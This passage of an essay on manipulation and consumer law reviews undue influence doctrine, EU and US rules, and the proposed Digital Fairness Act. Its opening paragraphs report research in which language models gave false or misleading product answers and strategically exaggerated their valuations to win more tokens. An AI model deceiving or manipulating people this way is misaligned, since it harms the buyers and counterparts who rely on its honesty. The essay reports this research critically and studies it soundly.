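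How manipulative a model was in one task barely predicted how manipulative it was in another, with an average rank correlation of 0.055. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least when selling products. In the sales task, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions about a product. The share of false or misleading answers depended mainly on whether the product was good, and much less on the instructions, which ranged from forbidding manipulation to allowing it.

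This is direct evidence of false content, because the researchers could compare the answers with a list of the product's real features and defects. It can't show that anyone chose worse, since no people were involved. Zaman and colleagues also make no claims about what the models intended.

One of their tasks does offer a rough way to measure something like intent. Two models divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each said it valued them. If both really value the tokens at 20, each gets 50, but a model that claims a value of 60 gets 75. When the researchers added penalties for exaggerating, five of the six models exaggerated less as the penalties rose, while Llama, Meta's model, hardly changed. The five seem to have exaggerated partly because it won them more tokens, the kind of pattern Carroll and colleagues look for. Llama's exaggeration seems less strategic, though the other player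 would lose just as many tokens to the same false claim.

Adapting the experiment by Sabour and colleagues would be the clearest way to test whether chatbots worsen the state in which people make decisions. Two groups would talk to the same manipulative chatbot in the evening. One would choose straight away, and the other would choose the next morning with the whole conversation in front of them. If the second group made far fewer harmful choices, the chatbot's success would have depended partly on the state people were in when the conversation ended. Two more groups would talk to a neutral chatbot, with one choosing straight away and the other the next morning. Comparing them would show how much of the difference came from an ordinary night's sleep. The researchers would also have to stop people from looking up the products overnight, because new information could also improve the morning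 groups' choices.

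## What laws count as manipulation

Judges have long had to ask whether a person would have signed a document in better conditions. An experiment can study a similar question by comparing people who choose late at night with people who choose the next morning, but a court usually has only one person's decision to examine.

### A resignation after forty hours without sleep

In June 1964 police in California arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity, which was then a crime. By his account, the district superintendent and his school's principal came to his flat after he had been questioned, booked and released on bail, and had gone 40 hours without sleep. They told him that they wanted to help, that he should resign immediately, and that there was no time to consult a lawyer. They also said that if he refused, the district would dismiss him and publicise the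 arrest. He signed a resignation. A month later a judge dismissed the charges, but the district wouldn't take him back.

In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the California Court of Appeal found no duress, because the school officials were legally entitled to start dismissal proceedings. It found no adequate claim of fraud, because Odorizzi hadn't alleged that the officials knowingly said anything false, and no mistake, because both sides knew the relevant facts. These grounds roughly correspond to coercion and deception. But the court let him sue for *undue influence*, which it described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". It didn't decide whether his account was true.

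Undue influence combines a susceptible person with excessive pressure. The susceptibility can be temporary, and exhaustion or grief may be enough. The court listed seven signs of excessive pressure:

- an unusual time
- an unusual place
- a demand to finish at once
- dire warnings about delay
- several persuaders against one person
- no independent advisers
- claims that there is no time to consult any

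Most of these are about the conditions in which someone decides, and the persuaders need not say anything false.

The court said a complaint about pressure would have been very unlikely if the superintendent had called Odorizzi to his office a day or two later, explained the options, and let him see a lawyer and sleep on it. This baseline is close to the comparison in the situational account's third condition. The case also supports widening the account to cover Henrik, who phoned Jonas because Jonas was exhausted, since the district hadn't kept Odorizzi awake either.

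Judges have sometimes inferred a steerer's purpose from the timing alone. In *Moore v. Moore*, which the California Court of Appeal discussed, four relatives of a murdered man persuaded his pregnant widow to sign over her share of his estate a day or two after the funeral. The signing could have waited weeks and nobody explained the hurry, so the judges concluded that the relatives had picked the moment because of her grief. In a Michigan case, a broker and four others woke a landowner at one in the morning and told her a commission agreement couldn't wait until daylight. The state's supreme court held the agreement invalid.

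The doctrine doesn't let a woman return a dress she bought on impulse just because the saleswoman used all her wiles. People who are briefly persuaded against their better judgment must normally live with the result, so akrasia, which is central to Noggle's Mistake Account, isn't enough by itself to undo an agreement. The doctrine wouldn't help Ana much either, because it lets people undo agreements they made under pressure, whereas she failed to end an agreement she had made freely.

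### Time to reconsider

Cooling-off periods let people undo choices they made in a bad state, without anyone having to prove manipulation. In the United States, a federal rule generally lets people cancel a purchase from a door-to-door seller until midnight on the third business day. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive generally allows 14 days for contracts made away from a trader's premises, partly because a seller at the door may surprise people or put them under psychological pressure. The directive also allows 14 days for contracts made by phone, so Jonas could catch up on sleep after his night shifts and then cancel the solar panels.

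Such a rule doesn't need an official standard for a bad choice, because Jonas judges the contract himself, in a better state. The confirmation box in the dark-pattern experiment couldn't offer people that better state. But a cooling-off period still requires the buyer to act, and it can't restore an evening spent scrolling.

### What the European rules require

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading practices, which fits the deception account, and also aggressive ones, which fits the impairment account better. A practice can be aggressive through harassment, coercion or undue influence. "Undue influence" means exploiting a position of power to pressure someone in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Authorities have to consider the practice's timing, place and persistence, and whether the trader knowingly exploited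 a serious misfortune or put onerous barriers in the way of ending a contract.

The directive normally judges a practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This standard leaves out much of what the situational account covers, because how circumspect a person is can change within a day. In a 2024 ruling about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. Vulnerable consumers get a separate standard, but the directive defines them by infirmity, age or credulity, which are mostly lasting traits.

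Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The word "otherwise" suggests that deceiving and manipulating people are two ways of impairing that ability. The article's examples include repeated requests to reconsider a choice and services that are harder to leave than to join. But Article 25 doesn't cover practices that already fall under the 2005 directive or EU data protection law. It also applies only to platforms, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, so it may not cover Ana's subscription firm.

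The AI Act has the longest test. In the 2024 Official Journal text, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or actually distorts it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is at least likely. An exhausted person who is otherwise healthy and comfortably off doesn't obviously have any of these vulnerabilities.

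The Act leaves partly open whether manipulation must be intentional. "Purposefully" suggests that it must, but "aim or effect" lets regulators act on results. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) offer a non-binding interpretation and call for case-by-case assessment. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines treat subliminal techniques as inherently covert, which brings that part of the prohibition close to the hidden-influence account. They also require a causal link between the technique and the decision.

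The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. The law firm Freshfields explains that the harm can be psychological or financial as well as physical, but €10 a month is hardly significant for one customer. The text does mention harm to a group, so someone could argue that small losses to a million customers add up to significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the much graver example of a chatbot that promotes self-harm.

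### American law and a comparison

The main federal consumer law in the United States prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money. To prove unfairness, it must show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses to many people can count as substantial.

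A practice can be unfair even if no one holds a false belief. In 1980 the FTC said it used its unfairness power to stop sellers from creating or exploiting obstacles to free decisions, not to second-guess those decisions. A phone line that opens only at midnight could be such an obstacle. But the firm would argue that Ana could have avoided the loss by staying awake, and a court would then have to decide how much effort is reasonable to expect of her.

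The table shows what someone has to establish under each rule.

| Rule | Technique | Impaired ability to decide | Changed decision | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undue influence in *Odorizzi* | Excessive pressure on a susceptible person | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU 2005 directive: misleading practices | Misleading information or omissions | No | Yes, or likely | No |
| EU 2005 directive: aggressive practices | Harassment, coercion or undue influence | Yes, or likely | Yes, or likely | No |
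| DSA, Article 25 | Design of a platform's interface | Yes, or deception or manipulation | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive | Yes | Yes | Significant, or likely |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting listed vulnerabilities | Not separately | Distorted behaviour | Significant, or likely |
| US deception | Misleading statement, omission or practice | No | Likely to matter to it | No |
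| US unfairness | Any | No, but the harm is hard to avoid | No | Substantial |

Because of the words "or likely", a regulator only has to show a likely effect. It can rely on the overall rise in failures to cancel, even though Ana can't prove that the late hours caused her own.

### The planned Digital Fairness Act

The Commission's proposal of 11 November 2026 would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Its general prohibition on deceptive or manipulative interfaces would cover every trader with an online interface, not just platforms. The regulation would also ban ten specific designs outright. These include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). The Commission could add to the list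 without new legislation.

The proposal goes further than existing law in addressing people's states. Its definition of vulnerability includes circumstances grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this wording comes from the old directive's rules on aggressive practices. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), argues that vulnerability online is situational, and that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how someone responds to pressure. This is the central idea of the situational account, but the proposal adopts it only for grave circumstances.

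In its impact assessment, the Commission favoured banning any personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but its proposal restricts only profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health data, or targets people the trader knows to be minors. The rule might therefore not cover an advertiser who targets adults when they seem lonely.

The proposal also deals with feeds. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that it and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act would count continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, as Sibony and colleagues explain, so a firm could distort a decision without selling anything. Article 17 would require an off switch for features such as autoplay and endless scrolling.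 Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, writes that the article covers features that a firm designs to encourage compulsive use and those that it could reasonably foresee having that effect. A firm that left the design to software therefore couldn't avoid the rule just by saying that it never intended compulsive use.

An off switch could let people decide in the morning how their app will behave at night, but only if they use it. Netflix viewers can already turn autoplay off, yet in the autoplay study many who disliked it had left it on. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that annoy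 people until somebody proposes weakening the law.

Parliament and the member states still have to agree to all this, and it would apply only a year after entering into force.

Meanwhile, regulators are using existing laws. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up to Prime without proper consent and made it hard to leave. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding against TikTok's endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. It argued that a constant supply of rewarding videos shifts users' brains into "autopilot mode". Although this is a claim about users' state, the Commission relied on the DSA's duties to assess and reduce risks rather than Article 25's ban on manipulation. It is also investigating Snapchat over compulsive use.

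### Ana's four cases

The invented exit fee is the easiest case. It is misleading under the 2005 directive and deceptive under American law, and neither law requires proof that Ana was tired or rushed.

The unnoticed cue is harder to classify. American deception law applies only if the cue misleads Ana. The FTC might treat the cue as unfair, because she can't avoid an influence she doesn't notice, but it would have to show substantial injury. The Digital Fairness Act's general prohibition could cover the cue if it counts as manipulation or materially distorts behaviour. The AI Act could apply if an AI system produced a truly subliminal cue, but probably not over a cheap subscription.

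Open nagging is probably not deceptive, but it can be aggressive under the 2005 directive if the firm persists long enough to impair Ana's freedom of choice. The new blacklist would make this much easier to establish, because someone would only have to show that the firm kept asking her to reverse her decision, not how the requests affected her judgment.

The late-night phone line would conflict with several rules. Onerous barriers to leaving are already a factor under the 2005 directive, New York City requires leaving to be as easy as joining, and the Digital Fairness Act would require firms to let people cancel online in a few clicks. But these rules mainly address the wait and the effort, so they would treat an hour on hold at noon much like an hour on hold late at night.

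A firm could respond by targeting Ana's state instead. The proposed law Stanciuc describes would require firms to remind people before a subscription renews. Suppose Ana's firm sends its reminder at 11:30 on Friday night because it has found that people who read it then rarely act on it. The reminder is accurate, and Ana can cancel at any hour with one click. If this breaks any rule, it is probably the general ban on manipulating people, and it would break that ban only if the courts accept something like the situational account.

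### Deception or impaired choice as the legal test

A firm can check its website for false statements, but it may not know whether 11:30 p.m. is too late to send a reminder. Penalizing firms for impairing people's choices may therefore punish them without fair notice, which is a serious problem when fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Deception is also easier to prove in court, and a law limited to deception gives officials less room to punish sales they merely disapprove of.

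Sunstein shares some of these concerns. He defends a moral right not to be manipulated, but thinks a general legal right could be vague and too broad. He would start by banning particular practices, especially those that resemble theft because they take people's money without their real agreement. Such bans would cover hidden fees and subscription traps, but would be less useful against a free app that takes up someone's evening, unless the law treated lost time like lost money.

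Yet a test limited to deception would not cover the pressure that officials put on Odorizzi in his flat, or open nagging. It also gives campaigners a reason to stretch the word "deceptive". EDRi (2026) wants interfaces that make leaving harder than joining to count as "deceptive by design", but a site can make leaving hard without deceiving anyone if it says plainly that leaving takes an hour. The law would be clearer if it called that obstruction. EU laws use verbs such as "coerce", "deceive", "manipulate" and "subvert" for dark patterns, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) says the variety has caused confusion.

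Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law already deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that it often does on paper, but says the need for complex legal assessments has let the practices spread. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, cites a 2022 Commission study that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. That figure doesn't measure how often these designs lead people to choose badly.

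Specific bans solve much of the notice problem. Lawmakers can prohibit a design because it tends to impair people's choices, and no one then has to prove impairment in each case. A rule that people must be able to cancel online works this way. Specific bans will sometimes prohibit harmless designs, and firms will look for methods the bans don't cover, such as the late reminder.

For those methods the law still needs a broader test of impaired choice, and evidence that sales rose shouldn't be enough to meet it. A regulator could take customers who had said they wanted to leave, send half of them the reminder at noon and half at 11:30 p.m., and count how many were still paying a month later. Something like the transaction test could do the same for a web page. EDRi wants traders to carry the burden of proof. That has some appeal because traders hold the data, and the judges in *Moore* also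 expected the relatives to explain their timing. But a small shop can't run an experiment on every email. It seems fairer to make the regulator show a likely effect first, then ask the firm why it chose that hour. If the firm had no warning that the practice was unlawful, the regulator could order it to change the hour and fine it only if it refuses.
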